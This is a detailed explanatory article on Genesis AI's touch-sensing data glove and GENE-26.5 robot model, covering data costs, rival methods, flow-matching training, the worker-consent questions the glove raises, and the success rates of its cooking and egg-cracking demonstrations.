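Cheaper hardware alone cuts the cost of recording by much less than a factor of 100, because someone still has to be paid to do the work. Suppose an operator earns $25 an hour and a $40,000 robot lasts for 2,000 hours of teleoperation. The robot adds $20 an hour, for a total of $45. A $300 pair of gloves that lasts as long adds 15 cents, for a total of about $25. The hardware is more than 100 times cheaper, but an hour of recording is only about 44% cheaper. If the glove also produces five times as many demonstrations per hour, the cost of each one falls to about a ninth. The saving is largest when an employer is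 already paying the person to do the job, because recording then adds almost nothing to the wage bill.

The glove could plausibly collect data up to five times faster than teleoperation, which is slow. But an hour of glove data may be less useful than an hour of teleoperation, which records movements the robot has actually made. A better measure would be how often a robot succeeds after training on the same number of hours from each method. Genesis AI has not published that comparison, and its most difficult skills still needed up to an hour of robot data each.

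### From synthetic data to human data

When Genesis AI came out of stealth in July 2025, it put more emphasis on simulation. It planned to use its own simulator to generate synthetic data at scale, alongside real-world data. Simulation is attractive because it can run thousands of virtual robots at once, doesn't tire human operators, and gives the exact force at every simulated contact.

By May 2026 the company was calling human data the richest and most scalable source of real-world supervision. Its main reasons were that human work already contains the variety of tasks and places a robot will face, and that much of the skill is tacit, such as an assembly worker's feel for a part. The company also wrote that manipulation makes up more than 80% of physical labour, and that almost none of it has been recorded.

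To simulate taping a cable bundle, engineers have to model the cables, reproduce how the tape sticks and bends, and find a way to teach the robot the right movements. A worker who tapes cables every day already makes the right movements with real cables and tape.

Simulation remained important, mainly for testing the model. Genesis AI reported that the models in its simulated tests had trained on no simulation data. The piano-playing policy was an exception, learning in simulation with guidance from human demonstrations. The press release also described a cycle in which AI trains AI in a fully virtual environment, so the company had reduced the role of synthetic data without abandoning it.

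### Other ways to record skilled hands

Researchers had been looking for alternatives to teleoperation for several years. In 2024 a group from Stanford, Columbia and the Toyota Research Institute presented the Universal Manipulation Interface, or UMI. A person does the task with a hand-held, two-fingered gripper that has a camera attached. Software reconstructs the gripper's path from the video, and a robot arm with a matching gripper repeats the movement. Because the grippers match, there is no difference in hand shape to correct. But the gripper's two soft fingers have no joints, so they cannot turn a straw round while holding it. Genesis AI also objects that hand-held grippers make people organise their work around collecting data.

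DexCap, also from Stanford in 2024, recorded the movement of the whole hand but not touch. Its gloves tracked the fingers with an electromagnetic field, as Genesis AI's do, and wearable cameras tracked the wrists. Software then matched the robot's fingertips to the human ones. The new parts of Genesis AI's approach are therefore the touch sensing, the matched robot hand and the planned scale, not the magnetic finger tracking.

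In 2025 another Stanford-led project, DexUMI, put the person's hand in an exoskeleton, a jointed frame that lets the fingers move only as a particular robot hand can. Software then replaced the human hand in the video with the robot's. Its developers found that DexUMI collected data about three times as efficiently as teleoperation, which makes Genesis AI's figure of up to five times look less surprising. DexUMI restricts the worker to the robot's movements and needs a new frame for each new robot hand, whereas Genesis AI wants to let the worker move naturally and build the robot to match.

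The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, describes a third arrangement from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. The person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from their own, and the robot hand copies their hand's movements. The robot hand touches the objects, so its sensors record contact just as they will when the robot works alone. The person feels some of the force through the joints. The recordings should suit the robot very well, but few people could do a normal day's work wearing the device.

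Two companies, Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure, meanwhile planned to collect large amounts of human data that did not include touch. Brooks cites reports from 2025 that Tesla was moving away from teleoperation and motion-capture suits for its humanoid robot, Optimus. Its workers instead wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they did everyday tasks such as folding a T-shirt. Figure announced a similar plan to train on first-person video, arguing that its robots see and move much as people do.

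The robotics company Generalist had a larger published total than Genesis AI, which says it aims to build the world's largest library of human skills. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports that Generalist had collected more than half a million hours with wearable devices it calls "data hands". That is over twice Genesis AI's figure, although the hours may not be equivalent.

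### Whether a robot can learn dexterity without touch

Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots, thinks training on video alone will fail. He was criticizing companies such as Tesla and Figure in autumn 2025, before Genesis AI announced its glove. He isn't neutral, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

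Brooks starts with speech recognition, image labelling and large language models, three successes of machine learning. He argues that engineers first put the data into a form that suited each problem, although developers often say the computer learned everything from raw data. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, a technique that came from telephone engineering. Image systems keep neighbouring points of a picture together, and language models break text into reusable pieces. People could do this because they had long known how to record sounds, pictures and words and reproduce them for someone else.

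Brooks argues that nothing similar exists for touch. Nobody knows how to capture it fully, store it or play it back, yet people rely on it heavily. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip, and scientists have found 15 families of neurons involved in touch.

Brooks's evidence includes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles, drops matches, and takes four times as long, even though she can still see the matches and feel with the rest of her hand.

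The videos support Brooks's argument but also show its limits, because the woman did eventually light the match. A robot without fingertip sensing might therefore manage some delicate tasks slowly, or quickly after much practice. Brooks also mentions a proposed set of challenges for humanoids that includes cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. In the May film, Genesis AI's robot wiped egg off its fingers with a towel. It is unclear how much the robot relied on touch, because the company has not identified the hands in the film, and one of the likely hand models has no touch sensors.

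Genesis AI's glove is an attempt to collect the data that Brooks says is missing. It records pressure along with the worker's movements, so a robot hand with the same sensors could compare its own contacts with the worker's. But human skin also senses stretching, heat and vibration, including the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Some receptors respond best at around 250 vibrations per second, so a sensor would need more than 500 readings a second to capture them. People also sense force through their arm muscles, which a glove does not cover.

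The proportion of video in the data is a bigger difficulty. Video gives some indirect signs of force, such as a sponge denting, a fingertip flattening, or a heavy pan slowing the arm, but an eggshell shows almost nothing until it cracks. If most of the 200,000 hours are video, the model has to infer the missing touch data from the smaller number of glove recordings. That may work for familiar objects but fail for those that look alike and feel different, such as a ripe and an unripe tomato.

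Genesis AI could settle much of this by training one model on all its data and another with the touch readings removed, then counting how often each one cracks an egg cleanly. If the two models did equally well, Brooks would be wrong about that task, and the company would have little reason to put touch sensors in its gloves.

Brooks has a second objection, which better gloves cannot resolve. A policy maps sensor readings directly to actions, but he suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. If so, a robot would also have to learn the plan.

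### The workers who wear the gloves

Much less is known about the people who supply the data. Genesis AI's press release does not say whether workers can refuse to wear the glove, whether they receive extra pay, or who owns the recordings. Sun and Gervet did not address these questions in their interviews with TechRadar and KLIN either. The report of more than 100 workers does not name their employers or countries.

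Consent is harder to judge at work because employees may not feel free to refuse a manager. For this reason, European data protection regulators doubt that employees' consent is usually valid, which is relevant here because Genesis AI is a French company. A head camera also films colleagues, computer screens and sometimes customers. The glove records precisely how fast each person works and how often they stop. An employer could use this data to discipline staff, unless a contract or the law prevents it.

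Other projects have been more open. Researchers from Meta and various universities published an account of how they obtained consent and protected privacy when they built Ego4D, a collection of about 3,670 hours of first-person video. Genesis AI could publish a similar account without revealing anything about its model.

Genesis AI calls the skill in workers' hands the world's most valuable physical expertise, and recording it with the glove costs least when workers receive only their normal wages. Those workers would also be helping to train robots that could later do their jobs. Gervet told KLIN that he expects the technology to fill labour shortages and free people for more creative work, but he did not mention any payment for the people being recorded.

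Sun told TechRadar that Genesis AI eventually wants to mass-produce the glove and send it to homes as well as businesses. In homes, the cameras would also record children and guests, who have no contract with the company.

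## The GENE-26.5 model and how it is trained

Genesis AI's recordings do not all contain the same kinds of data. Internet videos lack the touch data that the glove records, and only a robot's own recordings include its motor commands. If the model needed every kind of data at once, the company would have to discard most of its 200,000 hours. Genesis AI's research post describes a model that can learn from incomplete recordings because it treats language, vision, body position, touch and action as parts of one joint probability distribution.

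### One distribution, many questions

A joint probability distribution gives the probability of every combination of several things. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 recordings show people picking up an egg or a lemon with a light or a firm grip:

| | Light grip | Firm grip |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 45 | 5 |
| Lemon | 10 | 40 |

The same four numbers can be used both to choose a grip for a known object, which is a control problem, and to work out the object from the grip, which is a state estimation problem. The top row shows that people gripped the egg lightly 90% of the time. If only the grip is known and it was firm, the right-hand column shows that the object was probably a lemon (40 cases out of 45, or 89%).

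GENE-26.5 applies this idea to camera images, finger positions and pressures. No table could hold all their combinations, so a neural network has to represent the distribution. Genesis AI lists seven uses for it, which it calls conditional queries: the user fixes whatever is known and the model fills in the rest. The company does not define the seven, but these are their usual meanings:

| Use | What the model receives | What it fills in |
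|---|---|---|
| Control | An instruction, camera images, hand position and touch | The next movements |
| State estimation | Incomplete sensor readings | Hidden facts, such as the position of a thumb behind an egg |
| Inverse dynamics | The scene before and after a movement | The movement that connects them |
| Goal inference | The beginning of a task | What the person is trying to do |
| Generative simulation | The current scene and a planned movement | What will happen next |
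| Rendering | The positions of the hand and objects | The camera image |
| Value estimation | A scene and a goal | How well the attempt is likely to go |

Inverse dynamics could be especially useful to Genesis AI because a video of someone opening a jar does not record their joint angles. A model that has learned from the glove how finger movements change a scene could estimate those angles, making the video more useful for training. Value estimation requires examples of failure as well, so that the model can learn the chance of success. Skilled workers seldom fail, and the company does not say where it gets those examples.

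The model fills in missing data by denoising. It starts with random numbers in place of the missing values and adjusts them step by step until they fit the known ones. Genesis AI has not published its training procedure, but a common approach is to replace different parts of the recordings with noise and train the network to restore them. The network learns control by restoring movements and prediction by restoring later images. If a recording has no touch data, the training program ignores errors in touch.

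This approach cannot always recover how touch relates to motor commands when the two are recorded separately. For example, suppose a light grip and a firm grip look identical on camera. The glove recordings would pair that image with low pressure half the time and high pressure the other half, and the robot recordings would pair it equally often with weak and strong motor commands. Neither set would show that the strong command causes the high pressure. The distribution of images with touch and the distribution of images with commands do not determine the distribution of all three, so the model needs at least some recordings that contain touch and commands together. Genesis AI lists touch among the contents of its glove data, but lists only controls for its robot data.

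### Flow matching

Genesis AI uses flow matching to learn the distribution. Lipman, Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022) and tested it on generating images. A network learns to gradually turn random noise into realistic data, which for a robot are mainly movements.

Take a single finger joint and a recording in which the right angle was 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees. One round of training goes as follows:

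1. The program draws a random starting number, x₀, from a bell curve centred on zero. Say it draws 0.2.
2. It lays a straight path from the noise to the recorded angle, x₁ = 0.8. If t measures progress from 0 to 1, the position on the path is xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁.
3. It calculates the velocity along the path, x₁ − x₀ = 0.6. On a straight path at constant speed, the velocity is the same at every point.
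4. It picks a random moment, such as t = 0.5, when the position is also 0.5. The network receives the position, the moment and the robot's situation, and predicts the velocity.
5. If the network predicts 0.4, the squared error is (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04. The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

*Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026) gives the general formulas for the path, the velocity and the error. With c added for the robot's situation (what the cameras show, where the hand is and what the instruction says), the training goal is to minimise

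L = E ‖v(xₜ, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Here v is the network's prediction and E is the average over many recordings, starting numbers and moments. The program repeats the five steps millions of times.

When the robot is working, nobody knows the right angle in advance, so the model starts from noise, predicts a velocity, adjusts the angle slightly and predicts again. Suppose it draws 0.2 and takes four steps, each covering a quarter of the path. A well-trained network predicts a velocity of 0.6 each time, so each step adds 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, and the angle goes from 0.2 to 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. If it draws −1 instead, the predicted velocity is 1.8, each step adds 0.45, and the angle still ends at 0.8.

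This way of following the path is called Euler's method. Each step requires one run of the network, as *StocBench* (2026) notes. *Synergizing Transport-Based Generative Models and Latent Geometry for Stochastic Closure Modeling* (2026), a paper on physical simulation, reports that flow models often need only 10 to 100 steps for good results. Even ten steps can be slow for a robot. If each step takes 10 milliseconds, ten take a tenth of a second, during which a fingertip moving at half a metre per second travels 5 centimetres. Robot models therefore usually generate a short sequence of future movements, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out part of it while the model computes the next chunk.

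Two 20-joint hands have 40 finger movements at every moment, so an action chunk covering 50 moments would hold 2,000 numbers, before counting the arms. The model moves all 2,000 from noise to data together, so it can learn that the thumb and index finger close at the same time, which it might miss if it generated each finger separately. Genesis AI says it chose flow matching partly to preserve these "coupled temporal dynamics".

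This scheme fits language less neatly because a value halfway between two angles is still an angle, but no word lies halfway between "cup" and "knife". *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) describes a variant called discrete flow matching, which handles data such as text by jumping between separate states. Genesis AI includes language in its joint distribution but does not say whether it uses this variant or relies on another model to turn instructions into lists of numbers.

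### Two ways to pick up a cup

Flow matching is more complicated than predicting a movement directly, but it works better when a task has several good solutions. Suppose that half the people in the recordings turn the wrist left to pick up a cup and half turn it right. A model that predicts the movement directly can average the two and leave the wrist in the middle, where the knuckles hit the cup.

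If half the recorded positions are −1 and half are +1, a simple model that outputs one position and trains on squared error will predict 0, which appears in none of the recordings. Its squared error is then always 1. Predicting +1 would give an error of 0 for half the recordings and 4 for the other half, an average of 2.

Flow matching also trains on squared error, so it also averages, but it averages velocities. The network's input does not identify which recording and which noise produced a given point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, shows that the network's best possible output is therefore the average velocity of all the training paths that pass through that point at that moment. Early on, paths to the left and right grasps overlap almost completely, so their average points towards the middle. Later the paths separate, and a point's position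 shows which grasp it is probably heading for.

A wrist position of 0.2 at the very start is pure noise, so it doesn't predict the outcome. Halfway along, 69% of the paths through 0.2 lead to the right-hand grasp, and by three quarters of the way, 99% do. With a perfectly trained network and four steps, a wrist that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.15, 0.12, 0.18 and then 0.97. It drifts towards the collision at first, then swings to the right-hand grasp. A wrist that starts at −0.2 follows the mirror image of this path. Noise is as likely to be negative as positive, so the model produces each grasp about half the time and almost never steers the knuckles into the cup.

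The cup example also shows why the sampling path can bend even though every training path is straight. *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) traces this to the random pairing of noise with data, which makes the training paths cross. A sharply bent path requires more or smaller steps. In the example, the last of the four steps covers most of the distance but ends slightly short of the target.

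If the robot samples new noise for every action chunk, it could start towards the left of the cup and then switch to the right. The position of the hand usually prevents this, because the people in the recordings seldom switch sides once their wrist has turned. Sampling alone also doesn't favour good movements over bad ones. If a fifth of the recordings show a clumsy grasp, a model that reproduces them accurately will produce a clumsy grasp about a fifth of the time.

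The robotics company Physical Intelligence, whose π models are among the best documented in the field, ran into the second problem. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) warn in *π0.7* that simply mixing recordings of different quality produces a model that blends strategies and performs poorly. They therefore labelled the recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. A user can then ask the robot for a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes. Genesis AI has not said whether it labels its data this way, although its recordings range from careful glove sessions to material people post on the internet.

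### What language and video models contribute

Even 200,000 hours is small compared with the text and video that large AI models learn from. In a July 2025 statement carried by the Australian news agency AAP, Zhou said the company's approach builds on existing digital AI models. According to the research post, GENE can draw on vision-language models and world models.

A vision-language model learns from pictures and text together. If someone asks a robot to put the dirty whisk in the sink, such a model can identify the whisk, recognise the egg on it and find the sink, even if no glove wearer has ever washed a whisk. Genesis AI says vision-language models can represent the user's intention and the meaning of a scene.

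A world model predicts how a scene will change. Genesis AI defines the term narrowly, as a video-generation model that takes actions into account. A model trained on videos of thousands of eggs breaking may have learned that the white runs out as soon as the shell opens, so the bowl must already be underneath. A text-based model might be able to output that fact without predicting how the white moves.

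Researchers disagree about how much physics a video model learns. Wang Zhongyuan, head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said in the interview *对话智源王仲远* (董, 2026) that generating video is not the same as modelling the world. A video model can readily produce a herd of flying pigs, he said, and a robot relying on such a model might predict that it could run up walls. He also criticised language-based models because they learn about the world from words and miss the physical consequences. His academy's robot model, RoboBrain Orca, released in 2026, focuses on predicting the next physical state and uses many first-person recordings.

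Genesis AI's definition partly addresses Wang's point, since a model that takes actions into account has to predict the effect of a particular push or grip, which ordinary video generators don't. But the model would still have to learn about force mainly from the glove's touch data.

The research post says only that the joint distribution "can leverage both" kinds of model. It does not name any model Genesis AI used, or explain whether GENE-26.5 started from another model's weights or only receives its output.

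### Two other designs

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, uses many of the same ingredients but divides the work among separate networks. According to Ai and colleagues, it has about 5 billion weights. Four billion are in a vision-language model that started as Google's Gemma 3, and 860 million are in an "action expert", a smaller network that takes the larger model's internal signals as input and generates action chunks by flow matching. During training, the researchers prevent the action expert's errors from altering the vision-language model, which instead learns to predict movements in a coded, text-like form.

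π0.7 also has a world model, but it is a third, separate network, built from a 14-billion-parameter image generator called BAGEL. It produces pictures of the near future, for example with the fridge door open and the gripper in the right place on the handle. The action expert then generates movements that should make the real scene match the picture. A picture can show how to hold the handle, whereas the instruction "open the fridge door" leaves that open.

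The researchers randomly left out parts of π0.7's instructions during training so that it can work with or without the pictures and quality labels. This resembles GENE's handling of missing data, but on a smaller scale. The main π0.7 model always produces movements, while GENE's design would let one model produce movements, images, touch readings or goals. GENE's design could use more kinds of recordings, but it also makes the training problem much larger, because an image contains hundreds of thousands of values and most of them, such as those showing the pattern on the kitchen tiles, don't affect the task.

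*Genie Envisioner*, another robot system, is built on a video model instead of a language model. Its developers first trained a large video model on footage of robots at work, so that it learned how scenes change in response to instructions. A lightweight flow-matching network then converts the video model's internal representation into movements. The developers report training on more than a million manipulation episodes. Because the movements depend on the video model's predictions, errors in those predictions can carry over into the movements.

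Genesis AI has not shown that its joint distribution works better than either design. A fair comparison might look like the one in *GroundingPI* (2026), which attached the same action network to several kinds of pre-trained model, including vision-language and video models. Within each benchmark, it kept the robot data, training budget and method of generating movements the same, so only the pre-trained model varied. A similar test of GENE would train a joint model and a movements-only model on the same recordings, then count how often each completed a task.

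### From human recordings to a working skill

Genesis AI trains the model in stages, starting with pre-training, which uses most of the data. The model learns from people's recordings how hands move, how objects respond and what instructions mean. The company reports that larger models and more data improved results at this stage.

The company then trains the model on a small amount of robot data, a stage it calls aligning. (The term does not refer to an AI's values here.) The robot data can teach the model the motor commands and the arm's delays and errors, which recordings of humans don't include.

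Fine-tuning then prepares the model for particular tasks. Genesis AI does not make clear whether aligning is a separate general stage or another name for fine-tuning on robot data, and it gives data amounts only for individual skills. The company then plans to keep improving the model using feedback from robots and simulation.

Genesis AI says "most" of the challenging skills needed under an hour of robot data, or fewer than 200 episodes for skills shorter than 20 seconds. The two figures are roughly consistent, since an hour holds 180 episodes of 20 seconds. For a 10-second skill, 200 episodes take about 33 minutes, so the number of episodes may be the tighter limit for short skills. The company's post does not list the exceptions or give the amount of data they needed.

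Zhou gave Business Insider a slightly different account, which Lifeboat Foundation's *Meet The AI Robot That Can Cook Meals, Solve Rubik's Cubes* quotes from a Times Now article. He said that the company needed a few hours of human data and less than 30 minutes of robot data for a complex 30-second skill, such as some of those in the cooking demonstration. Half an hour is enough for 60 attempts. If "a few hours" means three, the human data includes up to 360 demonstrations of the skill.

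The research post's figure for data per skill excludes those human hours. They are cheaper than robot time, but a factory would still have to provide them. A company introducing a new 30-second assembly step might need a worker to wear the glove for half a day or more before the robot started practising. That is still much less work than manually programming a hand with 20 joints.

An hour of robot data can also take much longer than an hour to collect. After each attempt at cracking an egg, someone has to clean the bowl and put out a new egg. If that takes a minute, collecting an hour of data in 20-second episodes takes about four hours. Genesis AI does not say whether people teleoperated the robot to collect its data or the robot attempted the tasks itself.

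The company tested fine-tuning on real robots with two sets of tasks that it had excluded from pre-training. One set had simpler tasks with 20 to 30 minutes of data each, and the other had more complex tasks, including some like those in the May film. The company reports that models with more pre-training data learned the new tasks faster, needed fewer examples and reached better final performance, but it does not give success rates.

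Excluding a task from pre-training is difficult when the data include internet video. Genesis AI can leave out its own glove and robot recordings of egg cracking, but a large collection of online videos almost certainly includes people cracking eggs, and removing every one would be a major project. The company does not explain how strictly it applied this exclusion.

### One set of weights, with practice

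Genesis AI says that a single model with shared weights performed every task in the film except piano playing. Particle.news' *Genesis AI Debuts GENE-26.5 and Human-Like Hand in Push for Dexterous Robots* reports that the demonstrations were not zero-shot and that each complex skill drew on hours of glove data and less than 30 minutes of robot trials. These statements are compatible, since "shared weights" means that the tasks used the same model, and "not zero-shot" means that the model had already been trained on them.

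Genesis AI most likely gathered robot data for every skill and fine-tuned one model on all of it. If the film required 40 skills and each took an hour, the robot data would total 40 hours, or 0.02% of the 200,000. Such a small amount can still have a large effect because the model trains on it last, usually many times. The phrase could also describe a large shared network with small additions for each task, although the company's wording does not suggest this.

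Using one set of weights for all the tasks is an achievement, if the company literally did so. When a network trains on a new task, it often gets worse at old ones because the same weights have to serve both. A model that learned to press a centrifuge button might start pressing eggs too hard. Engineers can avoid this by training a separate model for each task, as many earlier robotics groups did, but then the robot has to switch models whenever the task changes.

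π0.7 had a different division between general training and practice. Ai and colleagues report that it made coffee with an espresso machine, folded laundry, peeled vegetables and took out a rubbish bag without any task-specific training at the end. Its general training data already included recordings from earlier, specialised models, so at least some of these tasks may not have been new to it. In a stricter test, π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a type of robot that had never trained on folding laundry. It did about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts at controlling that robot.

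The published evidence therefore suggests that π0.7 needs less final practice than GENE-26.5. But π0.7's robots use grippers, while GENE-26.5 had to control far more joints in tasks such as turning a straw within one hand. Because such movements are much harder, needing an hour of practice for them does not necessarily make GENE-26.5 the weaker model.

### What Genesis AI has not disclosed

The research post describes GENE-26.5 in enough detail to explain the idea but not enough for another laboratory to rebuild the model. The missing information includes:

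- The number of parameters. This affects where the model can run. At two bytes per parameter, a 5-billion-parameter model takes up about 10 gigabytes and could fit on a computer inside the robot. One with 100 billion would need about 200 gigabytes and probably a remote server, which adds delay.
- The architecture, including how the network combines five kinds of data and which pre-trained models it uses, if any.
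- The computing power and time that training required, without which nobody can estimate the cost of building a competitor.
- How the company filtered or labelled the recordings.
- The length of an action chunk and the number of flow-matching steps, which together determine how quickly the robot can react to a slip.
- The fine-tuning method, such as whether the company changes all the weights or only some, and whether it trains on all the skills together.
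- Ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to measure how much it contributes.

The design is hard to judge mainly because of the lack of ablations. The quality of the demonstrations could come mostly from the joint distribution, the glove data, a borrowed vision-language model or careful practice on each skill. By contrast, Ai and colleagues tested the main idea behind π0.7 by varying the detail in its instructions. They found that more varied data improved the model when each recording also came with a detailed description.

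Genesis AI added little in its simulator post three weeks later. It compared three models, called Small, Medium and Large, that differ in architecture as well as scale, but did not give their sizes or say whether any of them was GENE-26.5. On 22 November 2026, *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning* (Voss, 2026) still listed GENE-26.5 as the foundation model in the company's system.

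## Cooking a meal and cracking an egg with one hand

According to the TechCrunch article that AIChief reposted, Théophile Gervet's favourite of the May demonstrations is the cooking, because it is a long series of difficult tasks. The robot completes more than 20 subtasks in four minutes. It cracks an egg with one hand, chops a tomato, and uses a towel, a salt mill, a whisk, a knife, a spatula and a frying pan. Genesis AI calls the kitchen an "unsimplified, real-world setting". TechRadar's reporter describes the result as lightly scrambled eggs.

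Each tool puts a different load on the hand. A 1-kilogram frying pan with its weight centred 25 centimetres from the grip exerts a torque of about 2.5 newton-metres on the hand. A whisk is light, but the egg pushes it back and forth several times a second, so the handle slowly turns in a loose grip. The robot has to turn one part of a salt mill while holding the other still.

Wiping its fingers on the towel helps the robot handle the other tools. Egg white is slippery, so with wet fingers it would have to grip a knife harder to stop it turning. TechRadar's reporter found the wipe so ordinary that for a second he forgot he was watching robot hands. But viewers can't tell from the video whether the robot detected the egg on its fingers. If the people in the training recordings always wiped their hands after cracking an egg, the robot may do the same even when its fingers are clean.

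### Why one-handed cracking is hard

To crack an egg with one hand, a cook grips it, strikes it on an edge and pulls the shell apart, all within a second or two.

The hand has to grip the egg firmly enough to hold it without breaking the shell. A 60-gram egg weighs about 0.6 newtons. If a finger and thumb press on opposite sides, and friction is 0.3 times the pressing force, each has to press with at least 1 newton or the egg slips. Striking the egg takes a firmer grip, because the rim of the bowl pushes it back against the hand. *Quality and Processing Behavior of Egg White and Yolk*, a food-science study from May 2026, found that hens' eggs broke at about 48 newtons on average, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms. A hard, narrow fingertip can break the shell with less force because it presses on a smaller area.

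Robots still struggle even to pick up eggs. *VisForce* (2026) tested a way of showing a robot how hard its fingers are pressing and how hard they should press. The robot had to lift an egg and place it in a container. The researchers chose a low force that would let the egg slip and a high one that would break it. With a force in between, the robot succeeded 40% of the time. *Contact-Grounded Policy* (2026), which presents another method that uses touch, describes the same task as requiring small, well-timed adjustments.

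Soft surfaces make an egg easier to grip. In the *CRAFT* user study, people remotely controlled a soft robot hand and a rigid one. They secured an egg about 15 seconds faster on average with the soft hand, whose surface spread over more of the shell.

The strike is harder to control than the grip because its energy grows with the square of the speed, so a hand that moves 20% too fast delivers 44% more energy. A blow that is too weak leaves a hairline crack, and one that is too strong drives pieces of shell into the egg. The right blow also varies from egg to egg. In the food-science study, barn-laid and free-range eggs broke at almost the same peak force, but the barn-laid eggs had heavier shells, and the total area under their force curve, which the study uses to compare breaking energy, was about 26% larger.

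An intact shell is strong because its curve spreads the load, as an arch does. The food-science study recorded one clear peak in force when the shell broke, then several smaller peaks as the rest gave way. Once the shell cracks, a grip that was safe a moment earlier can crush the egg, so the fingers have to relax almost at once without dropping it.

The hand then has to open the egg without letting go. A cook typically holds one half of the shell with the thumb, index and middle fingers, and presses the other half against the palm with the ring and little fingers. The two groups of fingers move apart, and the shell opens like a hinge over the bowl. A two-fingered gripper can't do this alone, because it has to release the egg to open. A human-like hand can separate the halves, but the robot has to move many joints together while each group of fingers keeps its hold on a thin, wet piece of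 shell. Genesis AI says the step shows delicate force control and coordination between fingers, but does not describe how its robot arranges its fingers.

### Using the knife as a tray

The robot turns the tomato with one hand and cuts it with the other. The fingers holding the tomato have to keep it from rolling while staying clear of the blade, and each cut changes the tomato's shape.

To carry the diced tomato, the robot has to change its hold on the knife, because the blade stands upright for cutting but has to lie almost flat to carry food. The robot braces the knife against the cutting board as it changes its hold. The board takes some of the load, so the fingers can loosen and shift without dropping the knife. In mid-air, the fingers would have to support the knife while rotating it, and each finger would briefly stop supporting it when moving to a new position. Bracing the knife this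 way is an example of what roboticists call extrinsic dexterity, the use of outside surfaces or forces to move an object within the hand.

The robot then completes the transfer with both hands. Wet tomato slides easily on steel. If the friction is 0.2 times the force pressing the pieces against the blade, they start to slide when the blade tilts about 11 degrees, and a jerk of the wrist can dislodge them sooner.

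### Success rates for the steps and the meal

Genesis AI told Business Insider that many individual steps succeed 90 to 95% of the time, Notebookcheck reports. Cracking an egg with one hand and moving the tomato with a knife succeed only about 50 to 60% of the time. Particle.news' *Genesis AI Debuts Robotic Model GENE-26.5 and Human-Like Hand With Dexterous Demos* attributes the same figures to Zhou Xian and applies the higher range to most cooking steps. (Notebookcheck's introduction gives 60 to 70% as the success rate for difficult tasks, but the body of the article gives that range as the robot's speed.)

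At a 55% success rate, the robot would get six or seven eggs out of a box of twelve into the bowl properly.

Genesis AI has not published a success rate for the whole meal. The earlier estimate of 36% for a 20-step recipe assumed that every step succeeds 95% of the time. If two steps each succeed only 55% of the time, the estimate falls to 0.95¹⁸ × 0.55² ≈ 12%. Both estimates assume that the steps are independent and that any failure ends the attempt.

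| Assumption | Chance of completing the meal |
|---|---|
| All 20 steps at 95% | 36% |
| 18 steps at 95%, two at 60% | 14% |
| 18 steps at 95%, two at 55% | 12% |
| 18 steps at 90%, two at 50% | 4% |
| 18 at 95%, two at 55%, with one retry on the 18 easier steps | 29% |
| 18 at 95%, two at 55%, with one retry on every step | 61% |

Retries make a large difference. If a step succeeds with probability p and the robot can try it twice, the chance of success rises to 1 − (1 − p)². A 95% success rate rises to 99.75%, and a 55% rate rises to about 80%.

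However, the robot can only retry a step if it detects the failure and the failure is repairable. It can reach again for a spatula it missed. If it drops an egg on the floor, it needs another egg within reach and must detect that the bowl is still empty. A burst yolk does no harm in scrambled eggs, but a piece of shell does. The robot also has limited time for repairs, because eggs in a hot pan keep cooking while it tries again. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), cites this kind of time pressure as one reason cooking is particularly hard for robots. The reported rates may also already include second attempts, in which case adding retries to the calculation would count them twice.

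The steps are probably not independent either. For instance, a badly adjusted camera may cause failures throughout one run but not affect the next. If every step succeeded 99% of the time in half the runs and 91% in the other half, the average would still be 95%, but the robot would complete all 20 steps in about 48% of runs instead of 36%.

Dependence between steps can also lower the success rate for the whole meal. If engineers tested each step separately, with a dry hand and a carefully placed tomato, the robot may do worse at that step during a messy meal. If they tested complete runs, and measured each step's success rate only when all the earlier steps had succeeded, multiplying the rates would give the whole-meal rate exactly, even with dependent steps. Genesis AI has not said how it measured the rates, how many attempts it made, or whether a dropped piece of tomato counts as a failure.

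### Normal playback and human speed

Genesis AI labels the cooking video "Autonomous 1x speed". "1x speed" means that the footage plays in real time, whereas robotics companies often speed theirs up. Notebookcheck and Particle.news both report that the robot works at about 60 to 70% of human speed, so a person would need roughly two and a half minutes for the four-minute task. Neither says whether the comparison is with a professional cook or an ordinary adult.

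This is fast for a robot. Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. In their examples, one robot took 2.5 times as long as a person to make a sandwich, and Zippy, which cooks meat for professional chefs, worked at about 60% of human speed. They argue that slowness isn't the main obstacle to using robots, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. At 65% of human speed, it would do 13 hours of human work in that time, but only if most of the meals succeeded.

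The words "human-level" and "reliably" in Genesis AI's press release fit the robot's success rates much less well than its speed. The robot failed with nearly half the eggs, which would be too many for a human cook to be considered reliable. The research post's phrase "near-human level" fits the speed and perhaps many of the easier steps, but not the two hardest ones.

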